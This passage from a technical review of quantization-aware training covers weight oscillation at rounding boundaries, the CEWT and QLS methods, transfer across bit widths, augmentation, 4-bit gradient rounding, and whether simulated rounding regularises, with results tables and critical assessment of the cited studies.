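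Even the best-supported form of the flatness explanation concerns averages, so it cannot predict the result of a particular rounding. Nagel and colleagues' random roundings showed that results can vary widely even with the same grid and Hessian. A measure that used the exact rounding errors would capture this variation, but computing it would amount to rounding the network and testing it.

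## Training with rounding simulated

Quantization-aware training (QAT) disturbs the weights by the rounding error itself, rather than in a direction that raises the loss, as SAM does. QAT should therefore prepare a network well for the grid used in training, but it may or may not help on other grids.

### One step of QAT

QAT keeps a full-precision copy w of every weight. Each training step then does the following:

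1. It rounds the weights, q = s · round(w / s), where s is the quantization step.
2. It computes the network's output and the loss using q.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to q.
4. It applies that gradient to w, as if rounding had changed nothing.

The derivative of the rounded weight q with respect to the unrounded weight w is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in w usually leaves q the same. The straight-through estimator replaces that derivative with 1, so small updates accumulate in w until it crosses a rounding boundary and q jumps to the next grid value. After training, the developer keeps q and discards w.

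### A weight at a rounding boundary

The substitute gradient has a side effect, which Yang and Aamodt (September 2026), in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, illustrate with a single weight. The grid contains the whole numbers, and the loss is ½(q − 0.7)². The best grid value is 1, and any w from 0.5 up to 1.5 rounds to it. But the gradient there is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, not zero, so training keeps lowering w. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0.54, the steps are:

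| Step | w before | q | Gradient | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.56 |

The weight never settles. In the long run, q is 1 in 70% of training steps and 0 in the other 30%, so it averages 0.7, the value missing from the grid. A smaller learning rate makes w move less, but q still jumps by a full grid step. If training ends while q is 0, the loss is 0.245 instead of 0.045.

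An oscillating weight also disturbs other weights in the network. In a two-weight example from Yang and Aamodt, the second weight's gradient switches between −2 and 2 as the first weight jumps between 0 and 1. The second weight makes little progress because each update tends to undo the one before.

### Keeping weights away from the boundaries

Earlier remedies freeze oscillating weights or add a penalty that pulls weights towards grid values. Both need careful tuning, because too strong a setting stops weights from moving to a better grid value. Yang and Aamodt's method, CEWT, has no strength to tune. After each update it ranks all N weights in a matrix from 0 to N − 1 and replaces each with

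Φ⁻¹((rank + ½) / N),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point of a normal distribution. It then rescales the matrix to a fixed length. Four weights of −0.90, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 would become −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15 before rescaling. Their order is the same, but the cluster at 0.5 has gone. In a matrix with thousands of weights the changes are much smaller, and the method works well only above roughly a thousand weights per layer.

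Yang and Aamodt trained small language models from scratch, with weights and activations rounded to 1 or 2 bits throughout. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-style models trained with a variant of Adam and one of the study's three quantizers.

| Parameters | Full precision | 2-bit QAT | 2-bit QAT with CEWT | 1-bit QAT | 1-bit QAT with CEWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 million | 23.95 | 31.80 | 30.18 | 51.06 | 46.12 |
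| 127 million | 20.86 | 27.42 | 26.13 | 44.51 | 40.60 |
| 206 million | 17.52 | 22.73 | 21.77 | 36.76 | 33.20 |
| 332 million | 15.17 | – | – | 30.91 | 28.77 |

CEWT closes between 14% and 21% of the gap to full precision in these models and adds about 4% to training time. Across all combinations of model, optimiser and quantizer, it lowered perplexity in 98 of 99 comparisons. In the exception, a 1-bit model trained with the optimiser SSO, perplexity rose from 51.23 to 52.79, so the improvement is slightly less consistent than Yang and Aamodt state.

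It is less certain that the improvement comes from reduced oscillation. CEWT also changes how the quantizer scales each channel. In one 2-bit model, that change accounted for 0.83 of the 1.72 points gained, but the test did not include the new scaling without CEWT. A rival method that replaces rounding with random noise left fewer weights near a rounding boundary than CEWT did, but helped less. With a 1-bit quantizer, ordinary QAT left 24.0% of weights very close to a boundary and reached a perplexity of 52.85. CEWT left 11.9% there and reached 48.02, while the noise method left 0.2% and reached 50.61.

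The results for DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, are weaker. Yang and Aamodt trained it on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, using two quantizers:

| Precision and training length | First quantizer: QAT | First: with CEWT | Second quantizer: QAT | Second: with CEWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit weights only, 300 epochs | 60.22% | 61.04% | 61.32% | 61.18% |
| 1-bit weights only, 300 epochs | 56.41% | 58.88% | 57.08% | 58.70% |
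| W2A2, 300 epochs | 55.85% | 56.60% | 56.51% | 56.06% |
| W1A1, 300 epochs | 39.80% | 39.24% | 38.71% | 39.39% |
| W2A2, 600 epochs | 58.19% | 58.16% | 58.21% | 58.49% |
| W1A1, 600 epochs | 42.10% | 42.92% | 40.54% | 41.53% |

CEWT clearly helps with 1-bit weights. When activations also have few bits, its average gain is nearly zero after 300 epochs and half a point after 600. Yang and Aamodt attribute this to slower training, which delays the build-up of weights at the boundaries. Their explanation fits their finding that the share of such weights rises during training, but differences of a few tenths of a point between single runs are weak evidence for it.

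### An argument that the pull towards boundaries helps

Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, take nearly the opposite view: oscillation is what makes QAT work. They split the QAT gradient of a single weight into two parts. In the example above the split is

q − 0.7 = (w − 0.7) + (q − w).

The first part is the ordinary gradient, which pulls w towards 0.7. The second part pushes w away from its nearest grid value and towards a boundary. At w = 0.54, the two parts are −0.16 and 0.46, which add up to the 0.30 in the table.

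To test the second part alone, Wenshøj and colleagues trained networks with unrounded weights in the forward pass and added λ(q − w)/n to each weight's gradient, where n is the number of weights in the layer and λ sets the strength of the added term. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and Tiny ViT on CIFAR-10 and rounded only the weights, with one scale per layer. The table shows mean accuracy over five seeds.

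| Network and training | Unrounded | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 88.50% | 88.45% | 35.56% | 10.28% |
| ResNet-18, QAT for 4 bits | 87.75% | 87.76% | 87.71% | 82.08% |
| ResNet-18, QAT for 3 bits | 16.89% | 16.56% | 17.42% | 85.69% |
| ResNet-18, boundary term for 3 bits | 87.86% | 87.86% | 87.56% | 84.94% |
| Tiny ViT, ordinary | 96.11% | 96.03% | 21.57% | 11.56% |
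| Tiny ViT, QAT for 4 bits | 95.14% | 95.13% | 94.96% | 59.86% |
| Tiny ViT, QAT for 3 bits | 86.94% | 86.95% | 86.69% | 88.13% |
| Tiny ViT, boundary term for 3 bits | 96.47% | 96.50% | 95.35% | 88.68% |

At 3 bits, the boundary term does about as well as QAT. Smaller rounding errors relative to the step s cannot be the reason, because a weight exactly on a boundary has a squared error of s²/4, three times the average for evenly spread weights. The networks must either have become less sensitive to error or have a smaller step, and the study does not separate the two. The comparison is also unequal for ordinary fine-tuning, which lasted only about 4 to 6 epochs on average, against 25 or more for the other rows.

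With only three permitted values per weight (−1, 0 and 1 times the step), QAT did much better than the boundary term, reaching 77.02% versus 44.59% on ResNet-18 and 73.53% versus 13.51% on Tiny ViT. So the boundary term does not reproduce everything QAT does.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wenshøj and colleagues' method uses unrounded weights in the forward pass, so a weight that crosses a boundary does not change the network's output, and the gradient noise that Yang and Aamodt want to suppress does not arise. In ordinary QAT, the pull towards boundaries and the noise occur together, and the noise grows as the grid gets coarser, so oscillation may do more harm at 1 or 2 bits than at 3 or 4.

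### Accuracy at bit widths other than the trained one

The ResNet-18 with 3-bit QAT is an extreme case of dependence on one grid. It scores 85.69% at 3 bits but about 17% at 4 bits, at 8 bits, or with no rounding. Training used its full-precision weights only to accumulate updates, never in a forward pass. Tiny ViT does not collapse like this, but a finer grid does not improve its accuracy.

Training for 4 bits transferred much better. Both networks kept their accuracy at 8 bits, and ResNet-18 lost less than six points at 3 bits. Wenshøj and colleagues also found that transfer in some cases depended on how long training continued after accuracy at the trained width had levelled off. Their stopping rule was based only on results at the trained width, which may have made QAT seem more specialised than it needs to be.

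Protsenko, Kharkevich and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces*, offer an alternative that involves no rounding during training. Their method, QLS, gives every weight two trainable endpoints. At each step it picks a random point between them, independently for each weight, and computes the loss there. A penalty pushes the endpoints at least one quantization step apart:

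average of max(0, 1 − |w₁ − w₂| / s)².

After training, QLS takes the midpoint of each pair and rounds it. For example, if the endpoints are 0.22 and 0.34 and the step is 0.1, the midpoint is 0.28, which rounds to 0.3. That value lies between the endpoints, so training has already covered it. The same is true of any pair at least one step apart, because rounding moves a value by at most half a step.

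QLS trains for a low average loss under random errors as large as those from rounding, whereas SAM uses much smaller disturbances. QLS needs a second copy of the weights during training.

Protsenko and colleagues compared QLS with LSQ, a form of QAT that learns the step along with the weights. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and rounded the weights of all layers except the first and last. The averages are over three runs, and bold figures are for matching widths.

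| Training | At 4 bits | At 5 bits | At 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13% | 54.64% | 74.73% |
| QAT for 4 bits | **76.10%** | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| QAT for 5 bits | 71.02% | **76.41%** | 75.76% |
| QAT for 6 bits | 69.15% | 75.49% | **76.68%** |
| QLS for 4 bits | **75.85%** | 76.32% | 76.41% |
| QLS for 5 bits | 74.79% | **76.56%** | 76.72% |
| QLS for 6 bits | 73.92% | 76.04% | **76.82%** |

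Here, QAT for one bit width also helps at another. The network with QAT for 6 bits keeps 69.15% at 4 bits, where the ordinary network is useless. Part of that gap comes from the choice of range, since the ordinary network's grid stretches to its largest weight, while QAT's learned step can clip outliers. But QAT also partly specialises the network to its training grid. The network with QAT for 4 bits loses 1.1 points when it moves to a finer grid, which ought to be easier. The QLS network gains from the same move and loses less when it moves to a coarser grid.

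QAT and QLS perform similarly on a matching grid. QAT leads by a quarter of a percentage point at 4 bits, but with twice as much training QLS leads, 76.64% to 76.53%.

The quantization grid can also change while the number of bits stays the same. Switching to steps that are powers of two lowered accuracy at 4 bits from 76.10% to 72.45% with QAT and from 75.85% to 73.13% with QLS. At 6 bits, accuracy fell by 0.81 points with QAT and 0.21 points with QLS.

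QAT therefore makes a network somewhat tolerant of rounding in general, provided that the errors simulated in training are about as large as those quantization will cause. Alizadeh and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with QAT for 8 bits, failed completely at 4 bits because 8-bit errors are too small to prepare a network for 4-bit ones. With QAT for 3 bits or fewer, the weights can fit their grid so closely that even moving them to a finer grid harms the network.

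Developers who know the final format can accept this dependence, as Google did when it trained its QAT versions of Gemma-3 for one 4-bit format.

### Augmentation and starting weights

Augmentation had small and uncertain effects on the sensitivity of ordinary networks. Kur and Zhao (2025), in *Data-Augmented Quantization-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, studied it in networks that learn with QAT from both the labels and the outputs of a full-precision teacher. They compared simple crops and mirror images with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen transformation of random strength to each picture. The results on CIFAR-100 were:

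| Network | Precision | Crops and mirror images | TrivialAugment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | W4A4 | 75.62% | 77.97% | 2.35 |
| VGG-13 | W3A3 | 75.27% | 77.40% | 2.13 |
| VGG-13 | W2A2 | 74.67% | 76.59% | 1.92 |
| ResNet-32 | W4A4 | 74.76% | 75.11% | 0.35 |
| ResNet-32 | W3A3 | 73.70% | 74.09% | 0.39 |
| ResNet-32 | W2A2 | 70.62% | 70.20% | −0.42 |

Stronger augmentation helps most in VGG-13 and least at 2 bits. Coarse weights and activations limit what a network can represent, so a 2-bit network may have less capacity left for varied images. But the table gives final accuracies, and stronger augmentation often improves full-precision networks too. Without full-precision runs under both kinds of augmentation, the table cannot show whether sensitivity to quantization changed. If anything, the drop in accuracy from 4 bits to 2 is larger with TrivialAugment, by 0.43 points in one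 network and 0.77 in the other.

The best augmentation also depends on the data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a 3-bit MobileNetV2 did best with only crops, mirror images and small colour changes. Kur and Zhao therefore propose ranking augmentations by a score computed from the teacher's predictions. The score favours augmentations under which predictions vary within a class but remain correct on average. It ranked seven augmentations nearly perfectly on Tiny ImageNet (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.94) and moderately well on the two CIFAR sets (0.54).

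Starting weights mattered more than augmentation. At W2A2, VGG-13 reached 74.67% starting from the teacher's weights and 66.79% starting from random ones, a difference about four times the gain from TrivialAugment.

### Rounding the gradients as well

QAT usually saves no time during training, because the computer only simulates low-precision arithmetic. Newer hardware can do the arithmetic in 4 bits, so developers also have to decide whether to round the gradients. Rounding the gradients doesn't change the format of the finished network, but it affects which weights training produces.

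In *Not All NVFP4 QAT Recipes Are Equal*, Du and Rybakov (2026) trained a convolutional network, a standard vision transformer and a Swin transformer, which restricts attention to small windows, to outline tumours in brain scans. They trained versions of each with about 0.5, 4 and 14 million parameters. They compared seven 4-bit recipes with 16-bit training and scored the networks by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a network finds more tumour with fewer false alarms.

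With ten random seeds per setting, the Swin transformer stayed between 97% and 103% of its 16-bit score under every recipe. The two larger convolutional networks fell to about 84% of their 16-bit scores when the recipe rounded everything, including gradients, to the nearest value. Most of that loss disappeared with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average. For example, it rounds a gradient of 0.3 to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise, whereas rounding to the nearest whole number always gives 0.

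Du and Rybakov suggest that the convolutional network is more vulnerable because its training ends in a sharper region of the loss landscape. They did not measure curvature, and the networks also differed in optimiser and normalisation. The data cover only 110 patients. Across five different splits of the patients, the convolutional network's mean score was 0.747 at 16 bits and 0.725 with the best 4-bit recipe, a difference much smaller than the spread of 0.065 to 0.094.

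They also describe a failure in the smallest Swin transformer. Each of its attention scores is a sum of only 16 products of 4-bit numbers, so the scores are coarse, and softmax exaggerates the differences between them. Under two recipes, attention became almost all-or-nothing and the network predicted only a few different values. A recipe that used the same rounded numbers in the forward and backward passes lowered the network's score by only 0.003 points, possibly because its gradients reflected the rounding that would be applied to the network. But the ten-seed results for this network show no large loss under any recipe, so the failure may be specific to one run.

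### Sharpness-aware QAT

Protsenko and colleagues trace the history of methods that combine QAT with a search for flat regions. A 2020 method alternates between high and low precision while adjusting the learning rate. Sharpness-aware quantization (SAQ, 2021) treats the rounding error as a disturbance of the weights and trains at the disturbed point. SQuAT (2022) adds SAM's updates to QAT for transformers such as BERT.

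*QGen* weakens the case for combining QAT with a sharpness-aware step, because its ResNet-50s trained with QAT were already flatter relative to the size of their weights. The step may still help, as it did for ordinary networks.

### Whether simulated rounding regularises

Researchers have sometimes found that a network with QAT is more accurate than its full-precision counterpart, and have credited the rounding with a regularising effect. AskariHemmat, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2022), in *QReg*, tried to put this on a firmer footing. They model rounding as random noise δ on the weights, with mean zero and variance σ². For a network with output f(w) and target y, a first-order expansion gives

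average of (f(w + δ) − y)² ≈ (f(w) − y)² + σ² · ‖∇f(w)‖².

The noise acts like a penalty on outputs that respond strongly to changes in the weights. To test this, the researchers altered the test images in 19 ways, such as adding noise or blur, and averaged the accuracy:

| Network and data | Full precision | 8-bit QAT | 4-bit QAT | 2-bit QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 82.80% | 84.07% | 83.94% | 79.17% |
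| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 50.40% | 53.05% | 51.76% | 49.43% |
| YOLOv5n, object detection | 28.78% | 30.34% | 24.90% | 14.66% |

The gains at 8 bits appear in all three cases, but the noise model does not explain them well. Over the same range, the error variance is about 330 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so the penalty should be almost absent where the benefit is largest. The loss of precision could hide a regularising effect at 4 and 2 bits, but that does not explain the gain at 8. The quantizers also clip values at learned limits, which could regularise a network at any number of bits. Any regularising effect cannot be strong, because without weight decay neither the rounded networks nor the full-precision ones reached good accuracy.

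Later comparisons on unaltered images show little sign of regularisation. In Protsenko and colleagues' six pairings of network and dataset, 6-bit QAT changed accuracy by −0.13 to +0.43 points relative to ordinary training. 4-bit QAT lowered it in all six, by up to 2.5 points. Some of Kur and Zhao's 4-bit networks beat their full-precision teachers, at least partly because of augmentation. Their 4-bit VGG-13 scored 77.97% with TrivialAugment and 75.62% without it, while its teacher scored 76.24%.

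There is stronger evidence that random noise acts as a regulariser than that rounding does. With their weights left unrounded, QLS networks trained for 6 bits beat ordinarily trained networks in all six pairings, by 0.04 to 0.93 points. QLS draws new random weights at every step, as the noise model assumes, while QAT's rounding error changes only when the weight changes.
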